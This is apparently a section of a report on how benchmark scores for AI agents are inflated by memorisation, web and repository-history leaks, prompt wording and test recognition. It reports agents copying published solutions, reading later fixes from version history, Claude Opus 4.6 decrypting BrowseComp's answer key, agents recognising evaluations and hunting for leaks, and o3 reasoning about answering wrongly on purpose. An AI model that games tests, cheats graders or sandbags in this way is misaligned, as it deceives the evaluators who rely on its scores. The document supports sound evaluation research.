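All these comparisons assume that the evaluator knows when training ended, and sometimes even the developer isn't sure. In July 2026 Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5, whose knowledge cutoff was May, on 49 mathematics problems taken from the abstracts of papers posted in June, a month it chose to avoid contamination. Less than six weeks later, it reported results on the same problems for Claude Mythos 5.1, whose knowledge cutoff was June. It warned that that model's training data might include some of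 the abstracts and said it had not checked.

Without tools, Opus 5 scored 90.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 91.3%. Each model made 196 attempts, four per problem, so the difference is one correct answer. If Mythos 5.1 did see the abstracts, this comparison shows little benefit, though scores this high left little room for improvement.

Developers can also use tasks that people have written from scratch. DeepSWE, which has 113 long coding tasks of this kind, ranks the leading models differently from SWE-bench Pro. In the July results, Claude Opus 5 led OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by 79.2% to 64.6% on SWE-bench Pro, but GPT-5.6 Sol led by 72.7% to 68.8% on DeepSWE. The reversal could be because Claude Opus 5 had more exposure to public code, or because the models were tested with different set-ups. Anthropic generally took other companies' scores from their own reports or from public leaderboards. Anthropic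 also found that DeepSWE's hidden tests rejected some valid solutions by Fable 5.1, so faulty tests can lower a model's score.

New tasks also age. The January 2025 tasks in SWE-rebench are now old enough to be in the training data of every leading model, and *LiveBrowseComp*'s questions about the previous 90 days will eventually be old enough too. Badertdinov and colleagues released their full dataset partly so that developers could train agents on it. An agent trained on thousands of those tasks may have practised on the same repositories and the same kind of test that a newly collected task uses. Comparing the new task's date with the agent's training cutoff won't detect that advantage.

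### Tasks that the context cannot solve

Scientists check for hidden causes with a negative control, a test in which the effect under study should not appear. If it appears anyway, something else must be producing it. For a coding agent, a negative control is a task whose hidden tests require something that the bug report and the repository don't reveal. An agent that relies on the supplied context should almost never pass.

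OpenAI found many such tasks in SWE-bench Verified. It took 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that accepted only one way of writing the fix. In pylint-4551, for example, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which does not appear in the bug report. An agent that solves the problem using a function with a different name fails with an import error.

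In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description didn't mention. The human fix for sympy-18199 dealt with three separate reports about one mathematical function, but the agent sees only one of them. Models often fixed that problem but failed the tests for the other two.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, including django-14725, the task with the `edit_only` parameter. This case comes unusually close to showing that exposure caused a pass, because the trace shows the model recalling the detail that the tests required but the description left out.

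Thirty-one tasks are 6.2% of the benchmark, about as much as the best published score had risen over the previous six months (from 74.9% to 80.9%). Memory may not have produced all 31 passes, since OpenAI published the reasoning for only one. A model can sometimes guess a missing name. For example, the tests for pylint-4551 also import `get_visibility`, and an agent that follows the same naming style could guess `get_annotation`. Running a model whose training ended before the fixes existed would show how often guessing works, although such a model might also be a worse programmer.

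If all 82 flawed tasks were impossible without outside knowledge, an agent without that knowledge could solve at most 418 of the 500 tasks, or 83.6%. Anthropic has since reported higher scores, 93.9% for Mythos Preview and 96.0% for Claude Opus 5. Opus 5 failed about 20 tasks per run, so it must have passed at least about 62 of the 82 flawed tasks.

Some of those tasks were evidently difficult rather than impossible, because OpenAI selected them from tasks that o3 did not solve consistently but may sometimes have solved. Newer models may also be much better at guessing what a project's maintainers would have done. But memory is another obvious possible explanation, and Anthropic's conclusion about Mythos Preview is harder to accept for SWE-bench Verified than for Pro. It would help to check which of the 82 tasks Anthropic's auditor flagged. If Mythos Preview passed many that it did not flag,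 engineers could read those patches and judge whether anyone could have guessed the missing requirement.

Evaluators can also create a negative control by making a task's instructions contradict its tests. ImpossibleBench, released in October 2025, consists of such tasks. The meaning of a pass depends on whether the evaluator changes the instructions or the tests. In django-11451, the evaluator could rewrite the bug report to ask for an error when the username is missing, but keep the original tests, which check for the early return. An agent that follows the new report will fail, so one that passes has probably ignored the report and written the fix it remembers, unless it found the tests and worked backwards from them.

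The evaluator could instead keep the original report and change the tests to require an error message containing a random code. An agent that passes this version must have read the tests, tampered with them or found some other way around the grader. This version therefore isolates cheating during the run from the memory that the first version can detect.

Evaluators could also use near-impossible tasks to estimate the missing error rate for Anthropic's filter. If engineers have confirmed that passing certain tasks requires outside knowledge, and the evaluator has ruled out leaks during the run, the share of passes on those tasks that the auditor flags is an estimate of s. That estimate would probably be too high for ordinary tasks. A pass that depends on a remembered name such as `edit_only` leaves a visible match with the gold patch, but a model that remembers only the idea behind a repair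 may leave nothing for the auditor to find.

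## Did the agent find the answer somewhere else during the run?

Even if the model didn't learn the answer before the run, an agent with tools may find it during the run. An agent that can search the web may find a published copy of the benchmark with its answer key, or a write-up by someone who has already solved the task. A coding agent may find a later version of the project in which the maintainers have fixed the bug. The checks for earlier exposure can't detect this kind of copying. A search of the training data covers only what the model could have learned before the run, and a closed-book run removes the tools the agent would use to find the answer.

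### Answer keys on the open web

*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, August 2025) named the web version of this problem. Search-time contamination occurs when a search returns material from the evaluation set itself that contains clues to a question's answer. Under this definition, a biography containing a fact the agent needs is legitimate evidence, but a copy of the benchmark's answer file is not.

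Researchers tested three search agents from the company Perplexity on Humanity's Last Exam (2,500 expert-written questions), SimpleQA (4,326 short factual questions) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions, each asked four times). Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets and models, hosts many copies of these benchmarks. The researchers counted a question as contaminated if the agent retrieved a Hugging Face page with the benchmark's name in its address. By this measure, about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, about 1% of those in SimpleQA, and between 1.9% and 4.2% of the GPQA attempts were contaminated.

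On Humanity's Last Exam, Sonar Pro's accuracy was more than 10 points higher on the contaminated questions than on the rest, and Sonar Deep Research's was more than 20 points higher. The contaminated questions might have been easier, so the team reran them with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15%. Luck in the first run shouldn't explain the drop, because the team had picked these questions for the leak and not because the agent got them right. Comparing different questions hid the effect on GPQA, where accuracy was no higher on the contaminated questions than on the others, but blocking the site still lowered Sonar Deep Research's accuracy on them.

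The 15% drop covers only one website. When Han and colleagues limited searches to pages from before each benchmark's release, scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA also fell, which suggests that later pages had helped the agents. But the date filter relied on information that some pages lack, so it could let in newer pages and exclude older ones.

The formula for inflation, e × (p₁ − p₀), works for leaks too if e is the share of questions on which the agent reached one. With e at 3.4% and a fall of 15 percentage points, the leak adds

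0.034 × 15 ≈ 0.5 points

to the score, or about 13 questions out of 2,500. Even if the agent would otherwise have failed every leaked question, the leak could not add more than 3.4 points. For comparison, a score of 25% on 2,500 questions has a standard error of about 0.9 points.

Inflating a score by half a point can still matter, because a leak mostly pushes scores up however many questions there are, whereas sampling error goes in either direction and shrinks as the benchmark grows. A leak can also favour one competitor over another. Han and colleagues found that agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, perhaps because their tools could not read its dataset previews. They cite the 2.2 points between OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini on Humanity's Last Exam as a gap where a 3% leak might decide the ranking. Half a point of inflation could not reverse that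 order, but the maximum of 3.4 could. Leaks distort scores most on very hard benchmarks. If a model can solve 2% of the questions on its own and copies the answers to another 3%, its score more than doubles.

### Reaching a leak and gaining from it

A suspicious web address doesn't prove that the agent saw an answer. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguished three cases: search results that only link to benchmark-related sites, pages that contain the question without its answer, and pages that contain both. They ran an open agent, Tongyi Deep Research, on six medical benchmarks and had a language model check the retrieved pages for answers.

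The share of questions with a leaked answer was 24% (507 of 2,089) on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, but about 1% on the newer MedXpertQA. Suspicious links alone did not reliably help the agent. On two of the six benchmarks, it did worse on questions where such a link appeared than on questions where none did.

The paper reports that leaks inflate scores by up to 4% on 149 biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam. That figure seems too high. It matches the gap between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its score on the 77 where no suspicious link appeared (20.8%), but the two scores cover different sets of questions. The agent retrieved an actual answer on only three of the 149, so copied answers can have added at most 2 points.

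An agent can also find many leaked answers and gain little from them. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, another medical exam benchmark. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so the leaks cannot have added much. Memorisation is a bigger worry than search for those questions.

### Old competitions and newer code

CAISI uses a broader term, solution contamination, for cases where an agent solves a task with information it would not have in the realistic setting the task imitates. Using a later version of Django to solve a task counts as solution contamination but not as search-time contamination, because Django's code doesn't come from the benchmark.

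CAISI had an automated reviewer search its old evaluation logs and had people confirm the successful cases. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles from past competitions, the reviewer found GPT-5 using published solutions three times and o3 once. None of the other models, most of them older or weaker, succeeded this way. CAISI separately discovered that a Cybench answer had accidentally been left in a configuration file that agents could open. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 looked up newer code twice, and Claude Opus 4 sometimes viewed later changes in a project's version history, but never the fix for the bug it was working on.

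CAISI reports that agents succeeded through solution contamination in at least 0.3% of all Cybench logs and at least 0.1% of all SWE-bench Verified logs. These are minimums because the reviewer may have missed cases, and they are averages that include models that hardly ever did this.

Much larger effects have since turned up in other coding benchmarks. A repository usually comes with its version history, a record of every saved change. If the benchmark's designers set the code back to its state before the fix but leave later changes in the history, the answer is still in the agent's own workspace. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, found this fault in the public version of SWE-bench Pro. They ran 13 commercial models five times on its 731 tasks, with the later history present and with it removed, and did the same for four open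 Qwen models. The code to be fixed was identical in both conditions. These are some of the results:

| Model | Later history present | Later history removed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder Next | 57.75% | 43.39% | 14.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.45% | 50.58% | 6.87 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.67% | 50.01% | 3.66 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.90% | 56.58% | 3.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.58% | 53.70% | 0.88 |
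| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.00% | 54.50% | −0.50 |

The inflation is up to 6.9% in the paper's summary, but that figure leaves out Qwen3-Coder Next. Most of the other models' scores hardly changed, which makes the leak more harmful to comparisons. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from third to eighth among the 13 commercial models when the later history was removed. Its 2.9-point lead over its predecessor, Opus 4.5, became a 3.1-point deficit. If the later history was also available in the SWE-bench Pro runs, a leak of this size could explain part, but not all, of Claude Mythos Preview's 24-point lead over Opus 4.6 on that benchmark.

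Gupta and colleagues also counted the tasks that a model passed after opening the exact change that contained the human fix. For Opus 4.6 this was 4.67% of tasks, less than the 6.87 points it lost, probably because an agent can also learn the fix from nearby changes or later discussion. For GPT-5.4 it was 5.33%, more than the 3.32 points it lost, so the model could probably have solved some of those tasks anyway. Agents saw the fix at least as often as the count shows, but seeing it may have raised their scores by less than that.

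*Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) reports the same fault in SWE-bench Multilingual, where the set-up code had cleaned the histories of Python projects but not of projects in other languages. After the team removed the later history from 300 tasks, none of the eight models it tested scored higher. Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 points, Kimi 2.6 lost 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash lost 2.0. Each model ran only once per condition, so the smallest of these differences could be due to chance.

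### Closing the leaks

**Blocklists** stop an agent's tools from opening listed websites. They make the test only slightly less realistic because the rest of the web stays available, although blocking all of Hugging Face also removes legitimate documentation. But someone has to know about a leak before listing it, and access controls on the original dataset don't solve this problem. Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA both had access controls, but Perplexity's agents found copies that other people had uploaded without them. Some uploaders had also removed the canary strings.

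Anthropic used a blocklist and reviewed the traces when it tested Claude Opus 4.6 on Humanity's Last Exam. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged runs in which the model seemed to have retrieved answers, people checked them, and Anthropic marked the confirmed cases wrong. An improved screen later found three more cases, which lowered the score from 53.1% to 53.0%.

Restricting an agent's searches to trusted sources makes leaks less likely only if the benchmark's questions come from other sources. Valyu, a research agent that seems to favour curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, reached no leaked answers on the 100 MedQA questions. On PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles, Wang, Zhang and colleagues found leaked answers for 78% of questions.

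**A fixed document collection** can replace the live web. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) built one for BrowseComp. They gave o3 each question with its answer and had it search for web pages that supported every clue. Student annotators then checked the evidence, marked the relevant passages and looked for missing pages. To make the search difficult, the team split each question into about seven simpler ones and added pages from ordinary web searches for those. Every agent searches the resulting 100,195 documents under the same conditions.

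With a fixed collection, evaluators can also measure the agent's performance separately from its search engine's. GPT-5 scored 55.9% with a traditional keyword search and 70.1% with a search engine that compares meanings. GPT-4.1 scored 14.6% with the keyword search, but 93.5% when it received all the supporting documents directly. A score on the live web combines the agent's performance with the search engine's, and the search engine may change between tests.

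This approach narrows the test, because the team kept only 830 of BrowseComp's 1,266 questions. They dropped 124 because o3 supplied no usable evidence, 137 because a cited page could not be retrieved, and 175 during the human check. The remaining questions therefore lean towards those whose evidence another AI model could find. The collection is also tiny compared with the web. To test whether this mattered, Chen, Ma and colleagues enlarged it to 9.8 million documents. The paper describes this as roughly ten times larger, but it is nearly a hundred times larger. The team concluded that the comparisons between systems still held. But they tested only two weak agents, and the accuracy of one of them, Qwen3-32B with the better search engine, fell from 10.4% to 7.1%.

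*CORE* (2026) uses larger collections, with 6.1 million Wikipedia articles from November 2023 for one set of BrowseComp questions and 553 million web documents, gathered independently of the benchmark, for another. The Wikipedia collection is more than a year older than BrowseComp, so none of its articles can quote a leaked answer. A collection assembled after a benchmark's release can contain copies of the questions, but evaluators can search it once and delete them.

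**Working offline** suits coding tasks better than search tasks. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes a policy of running coding evaluations without internet access, but letting agents in hacking evaluations install software packages and visit approved websites. CAISI's agents had mostly used the internet to install packages, which an evaluator can do for them in advance. Some had also consulted online documentation, as a programmer would, which they can't do in an offline test.

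Disabling internet access doesn't stop leaks inside the workspace. Gupta and colleagues disabled it, and Opus 4.6 still gained almost 7 points from the project's history. Blocking the history doesn't stop leaks from the web either, and *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) warns that closing only one of the two is not enough.

**Removing project history** can be total or partial. The vulnerability benchmark keeps one snapshot of the code and no history. This is easy to check, but it takes away old changes, which programmers often read to learn when a bug appeared and why someone wrote the code that way. *SWE-Time* (2026) keeps the real history up to a cutoff date for each task and removes everything later. An older change may occasionally show how to fix the bug, particularly if the same bug has come back. But an expert could have read that change while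 the bug report was still open, so it seems reasonable to let the agent read it too.

### Marked wrong or run again

When evaluators find a leak after the benchmark has run, they have to decide what to do with the affected answers. Anthropic used two rules for Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp. For the best single-agent version, it marked three flagged answers wrong without rerunning the questions, and the score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%. For the multi-agent version, it reran the 11 flagged questions. Eight answers were still correct, so that score also fell by three questions, to 86.57%.

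Marking an answer wrong assumes that the agent would have failed without the leak. At the multi-agent version's rate of eight in eleven, about two of the single agent's three answers would have been correct again in a second run. Scoring the two versions by different rules also affects the comparison. The multi-agent version leads by 2.8 points in the corrected scores, but if Anthropic had marked all of that version's flagged answers wrong as well, its score would have been 85.94% and its lead 2.2 points.

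Rerunning a question after the agent finds a leak can bias its score upward. An agent may be more likely to find a leak when it is stuck, because it keeps searching. The rerun then gives it a second chance at a question it was about to fail, but questions it failed without finding a leak are not rerun.

Suppose an agent can succeed in half of its attempts without help and always copies a leaked answer when it finds one. The table shows how each rule would score the agent in two cases, one where it finds a leak every time it gets stuck and one where it finds leaks at random in a tenth of its runs. Its true score is 50% in both cases.

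| Rule | Finds a leak whenever stuck | Finds leaks at random |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 100% | 55% |
| Discard flagged attempts | 100% | 50% |
| Run flagged questions again | 75% | 50% |
| Mark flagged answers wrong | 50% | 45% |

The true score generally lies between the score from marking leaked answers wrong and the score from rerunning those tasks, provided the evaluator has caught every leak and the runs that reached one were going no better than usual. This fails if a rerun finds another copy of the answer, which can happen when the blocklist is incomplete.

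CAISI suggests discarding affected runs when cheating is rare and automatically failing them when it is common. Failing them makes sense as a penalty if the instructions clearly prohibited the lookup, although CAISI admits that its own Cybench instructions did not tell agents to avoid published solutions. Failing them is least accurate as a measure of ability when leaks are common. On MedMCQA, Tongyi Deep Research scored 87.3% with search. Marking a question wrong whenever the agent had seen its answer would lower that to about 64%, below the 72.5% it scored without search.

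Rerunning the whole benchmark with the leak closed avoids both biases, because every question gets one attempt under the same conditions. If that is too expensive, evaluators can rerun the flagged questions and publish the score under both rules. For the multi-agent version of Opus 4.6, the range would be 85.94% to 86.57%.

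## Did the wording of the prompt produce the success?

Blocking websites and deleting project history won't help if the answer is in the prompt. Besides the benchmark's question, an agent's prompt usually contains instructions and sometimes worked examples from the scaffold, and it may include text added by the model's provider. Kirgis and colleagues note that this mix of sources can make it hard to reconstruct exactly what an agent was given.

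### Answers, hints and formats

TAU-bench Airline (also written τ-bench) tests whether an agent can handle a simulated customer's flight bookings while following the airline's policy. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues ran it with the benchmark's official few-shot agent, a scaffold that puts solved examples in the prompt. They had spent about $1,000 on these runs when they found, through an automated search of the traces, that the file of examples included tasks from the test set. They discarded every result from that scaffold. They gave no scores for examples that excluded the test tasks, so the size of the effect is unknown. Comparing the examples with the test tasks before the first run would have caught the error for almost nothing.

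A model that has seen the benchmark can also recall the answer from the task's identifier, as Gemini 3 Flash did with django-11099. The identifier may appear in a folder name too, so deleting it from the instructions isn't always enough.

Some bug reports contain the complete fix. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a manual review by Aleithan and colleagues of 251 patches that an early GPT-4 agent wrote for SWE-bench. The bug report included the complete fix in 32.67% of the cases. According to *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025), the agent's score fell from 12.47% to 3.97% without the instances that the review found suspicious. The agent lost about 70% of its passes, so complete fixes in the bug reports can explain at most about half of the fall. An evaluator can measure the effect of copying from the report by deleting the suggested fix and running the task again.

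Hints can also come from the scaffold. CORE-Agent has prompts written specifically for CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce the results of research papers. Kapoor and colleagues found that CORE-Agent beat a general-purpose scaffold in 9 of 12 comparisons using the same models. The prompts may not be responsible, since the scaffolds also have different tools. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) traced another task-specific scaffold's apparent advantage, on TAU-bench Airline, to an error in the evaluation software.

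Scores can depend on the format of an answer. AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, told agents to return a blank answer if they couldn't find the information, while a scaffold told them to return an answer and set a separate field to "false". Some models submitted their reasons for abstaining as the answer, which lowered their scores. An instruction can also put a less obedient model ahead. AssistantBench told agents not to guess, and Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes followed this so strictly that it withheld answers after finding the right information, while some other agents scored higher by guessing.

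Developers can fit a scaffold to a benchmark without putting any answers in the scaffold. Badertdinov and colleagues warn that teams often tune their scaffolds on parts of SWE-bench, which is why SWE-rebench uses one simple scaffold with identical prompts for every model. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) cites evidence that gains from optimising on one coding benchmark carry over poorly to others, though it doesn't establish why.

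Testing models in a single shared scaffold can also skew the comparison. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) compared open models on SWE-bench Verified in two scaffolds. In the minimal nano-agent scaffold, Devstral-2 scored 63.5% and DeepSWE-preview 31.4%. In R2E-Gym, which developers had used to train DeepSWE-preview, the two were nearly tied at 34.9% and 34.4%. That training may explain DeepSWE-preview's 3-point gain, but most of the change came from Devstral-2 losing almost 29 points.

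The style of the request may also affect whether an agent succeeds. *Saving SWE-Bench* (2025) rewrites formal bug reports as messages like those developers send to chat assistants, and argues that the original style leads benchmarks to overestimate agents' abilities. This could be because models are familiar with the formal reports or because those reports contain more detail.

### How much rewording changes a score

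The broadest agent results come from Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, who tested 15 models on two benchmarks. One was GAIA, with 165 questions that require web browsing, handling files and several steps of reasoning. The other was a set of 26 τ-bench airline tasks that earlier reviewers had checked for errors. The team ran each original task five times and had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of it. They define prompt robustness as

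R = min(accuracy with paraphrases / accuracy with original wording, 1)

An agent with an R of 0.9 keeps 90% of its original score. Princeton University's *Robustness on GAIA*, a page of results from this project, lists values from 0.60 to 0.94 for 12 agents. The most accurate agent scored 74.7% and had an R of 0.94, so it lost about 4.5 points. An agent that scored 34.7% had an R of 0.60, so it lost about 14 points. All six agents with accuracy above 37% kept at least 87% of their scores, while the other six kept 60% to 84%. On the airline tasks, Princeton University's *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists values from 0.74 to 1.00 for 13 agents.

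The formula never gives more than 1, so an agent that does better with the paraphrases by luck gets 1, while one that does worse by luck gets less. Even if rewording had no effect, about half of the agents would fall below 1. All 12 agents fell below 1 on GAIA, and 12 of 13 did on the airline tasks, so the paraphrases almost certainly lowered scores overall. But one agent's value of 0.95 or 0.98 on only 26 tasks could easily be due to chance.

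The paraphrases may have lowered scores because the agents knew the original wording, or because GPT-4o lost details when it rewrote the questions. Evaluators can check for lost details. For *AgentRobustBench* (2026), GPT-5.4 compared 50 pairs of texts for each type of change and rated them from 1 (the intent is broken) to 5 (the intent and information are identical). It gave all 50 reworded queries a 5. They may all have kept the intent and information intact, or GPT-5.4 may have been too lenient. Adding some paraphrases that deliberately omit a detail would help to show which.

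The effect also depends on which words change. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) tested four small agents, built on a 7-billion-parameter model, in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of simple science experiments. Rewording the instructions lowered their scores by 10.1% to 20.3%. Scores stayed close to the original 50.9 when only the descriptions of actions changed, ranging from 50.4 to 52.2, but fell to 29.9 when synonyms replaced the names of objects. Reinforcement learning had not damaged the models' knowledge of the synonyms' meanings, so the agents apparently failed to connect a synonym with the object in front of them.

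The effect of wording varies even more in tests of single answers, without an agent loop. In *Measuring the Microtask Eligibility Gap* (2026), the very small Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.913 with one wording and 0.551 with a neutral paraphrase. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), Messing found accuracy between 83.9% and 85.3% across four wordings of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Evaluators have no standard correction for wording that they could apply to a published score.

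### Sixteen runs

Scores also vary when the wording stays the same. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each combination of model, scaffold and settings ten times on the same 500 tasks, and each combination's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Scores still varied when the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token, was set to zero. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then followed different strategies.

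Some of the variation can come from the grader. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), which uses a language model as a judge, reports a standard deviation of 1.21 points across three complete runs with GPT-5.4. When the judge graded one fixed set of GPT-5.4's traces three times, the standard deviation was still 0.95 points.

An evaluator therefore needs to test several wordings of the prompt and run each one several times. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) combines repeated runs with increasing levels of rewording. Messing adds that all the wordings should keep the same task content, answer format and level of reasoning, because a prompt that asks for a different kind of answer may test something else.

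Suppose an agent attempts the same 100 tasks four times with each of four wordings. The table gives the number of passes.

| Wording | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62 | 57 | 61 | 60 | 60 |
| Paraphrase A | 61 | 64 | 60 | 63 | 62 |
| Paraphrase B | 52 | 48 | 53 | 51 | 51 |
| Paraphrase C | 60 | 58 | 61 | 57 | 59 |

The numbers within each row differ only because of run-to-run variation. Their variance, pooled over the four rows, is 4, which is a standard deviation of 2 points. The four averages in the last column have a variance of 23.3. A little of that is also run-to-run variation, because each average covers only four runs, so the evaluator subtracts it:

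wording variance = 23.3 − 4/4 = 22.3

The standard deviation between wordings is therefore about 4.7 points, more than twice the standard deviation between runs. The evaluator could not have separated these two sources of variation with only the first column. *Brittlebench* (2026) used one run for each combination of question and wording, so it treats its estimate of prompt sensitivity as an upper bound.

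More runs of the same wording don't reduce the uncertainty about wording. For V wordings with R runs each, a simplified version of Messing's formula is

variance of the average score = (wording variance)/V + (run variance)/(V × R)

If the evaluator uses all 16 runs on one wording, the standard error is about 4.8 points. It falls to 2.4 with four runs of each of four wordings, and to 1.3 with one run of each of 16 wordings. Messing's full formula also includes differences between tasks and judges, and treats different scaffolds as different prompts.

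In this example the agent is sensitive to wording, but the original wording didn't produce its success. The original wording's average of 60 lies between those of paraphrases A and C, and nearly all the variation comes from paraphrase B. The evaluator should read B to see whether it left something out. If all three paraphrases had averaged about 51, the original wording would have added about 9 points, either because it was familiar to the agent or because it was clearer. The evaluator should also compare the wordings task by task, as in a context ablation.

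Two more prompts help find the cause. The first is the original with the identifier removed, including from any folder name. If the pass rate reliably drops, the agent was probably using the identifier to recall the task.

The second prompt is as long as the original but lacks the relevant content. For django-11451, the evaluator could keep the request to fix a bug and replace the description with an equally long passage from Django's guide for contributors. An agent that still passes must have got the details from somewhere else, such as memory, a leak or a hint in the scaffold. The lengths match because a much shorter prompt might change the agent's behaviour for unrelated reasons. The same method can test the effect of worked examples. Kapoor and colleagues could have measured the effect of their leak by replacing the test tasks with equally long examples from outside the test set.

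These comparisons need enough runs to be useful. If the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points, as is typical in Bjarnason and colleagues' results, the difference between two prompts run five times each has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so an identifier that adds one point to the score would probably go unnoticed.

### What a paraphrase leaves unchanged

An agent can score consistently across many paraphrases while relying on memory. Rewording django-11451 doesn't change the bug, the code or the two-line fix, so a model that remembers the fix can still recognise the task. An agent that had memorised every answer could get a perfect 1.00 for prompt robustness.

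This fits the tests by Chen and colleagues, in which rewording the bug reports barely changed the scores but disguising the repositories lowered them. Spiesberger and colleagues raised scores by training on reworded questions, so what a model learns need not depend on one wording either.

Stable results across different prompt wordings don't show that an agent is capable either. The only agent with a prompt robustness of 1.00 on the airline tasks had the lowest accuracy of the 13, at 32.1%.

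### When the agent recognises a benchmark

A prompt can also reveal that the task is a test. In July 2026 the company Snorkel reported how often this showed in agents' traces on Senior SWE-Bench, its coding benchmark. Ehrenberg (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, gives these figures from 50 of the benchmark's 100 tasks, alongside the solve rates on the leaderboard:

| Model | Trials with signs of recognition | Basic solve rate |
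|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 49.0% | 46.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16.7% | 39.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 6.0% | 39.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.0% | 56.8% |

Snorkel's staff read a sample of traces for signs such as a mention of hidden tests, then gave those examples to an AI agent that checked every trial. Ehrenberg reports no error rate for this check. The percentages are consistent with 24 of 49 trials for Fable 5 and 8 of 48 for Opus 4.8. Those counts would give 95% intervals of about 36% to 62% and 9% to 30%, so the difference between the two models is unlikely to be chance.

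The counts don't show that recognition caused any of the successes. GPT-5.5 had the fewest signs of recognition and the highest basic solve rate. Ehrenberg doesn't give separate pass rates for each model's trials with and without these signs. Those rates would still be hard to interpret, because an agent may start to wonder about a task when it gets stuck. In one published example, Opus 4.8 remarked at turn 49 that it was working on a benchmark task with a deliberately introduced bug.

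The count also misses cases where a model recognizes an evaluation but doesn't write that down. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers could use a model's internal activations to distinguish evaluation prompts from ordinary ones, with an AUC above 0.7 for all six models tested. The classifiers may partly be detecting differences in style, but a trace that doesn't mention an evaluation is still weak evidence that the model took the task for real work.

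The agent's next step is more informative. In the published examples, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 were both looking for a leak. Opus 4.8 decided to compare the code with an earlier version to find the introduced bug, and Fable 5 checked whether it could look up the original project's change online. GPT-5.5 instead planned to accept several likely field names so that hidden tests could use any of them. That could raise a score without a leak, since hidden tests sometimes require names that the task doesn't mention.

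Recognition can lead directly to an answer. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption*, Claude Opus 4.6 identified BrowseComp during a run and decrypted its answer key. But in Snorkel's first published results, fewer than 1% of trials showed signs of successful cheating, which was far less often than Fable 5 showed signs of recognition. Snorkel has since limited internet access to an approved list of sites, and by default its leaderboard now covers only the 88 tasks on which no agent had cheated successfully.

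Recognizing a test can also lower a model's score. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) warns that such recognition can make evaluators overestimate or underestimate a model. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should deliberately answer physics questions wrongly to avoid a penalty for doing too well.

To measure the effect on success, an evaluator has to change only the cues that suggest a test. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) compares two styles of prompt on GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model. One has headings like a marking scheme's and asks the model to show its work, while the other resembles an ordinary request and asks only for the answer. Showing its work may help a model whether or not it suspects a test, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of recognizing one. In a cleaner experiment, a random half of the runs would include a sentence saying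 that the task is a benchmark, and the rest would include a neutral sentence of the same length. Running it with the known leaks open and then closed would show whether any gain came from looking up answers.

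## How do people annotate an agent's turns?

To find out where an agent got its answer in a particular run, annotators have to read the trace. Rewording a prompt or removing a repository can change the agent's pass rate, but the pass rate doesn't show the source of the answer in a single run. Annotators label the trace piece by piece, following a codebook that defines the labels and explains how to handle doubtful cases.

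### Turns, claims and actions

The turn is the easiest unit to label because the scaffold has already divided the trace into turns. In *HANSEL* (2026), annotators marked each step a web agent took as evidence or non-evidence. A step is evidence if a reader needs it to trace or verify how the agent reached its answer. Choosing a search filter can count, and so can opening a page that states a fact. Steps that repeat earlier information or explore something the answer doesn't use are non-evidence.

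But a single turn can mix information from several places. A coding agent may write a fix that combines a function it has just read with a name it remembers from training. *TRACER* (2026) annotates individual claims instead of whole turns. It links each sentence of an agent's answer to a passage in a tool result and records whether the sentence quotes the passage, condenses it or draws an inference from it. This takes more work than annotating turns, and it suits written answers better than code.

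Annotators can also label actions. In *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), Zhang, Sun and colleagues looked for actions that were unfaithful to the instructions, the history of the run or what the agent could currently observe. In one run, the agent tried to open a chat with Mark Johnson but stayed in its chat with Mike Chen, then sent Mike the password meant for Mark. Zhang and colleagues treat unfaithful actions as a subset of wrong actions. That definition doesn't work for tracing where answers came from, because a memorised fix may be right even though it has no source in the context.

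### A codebook for provenance

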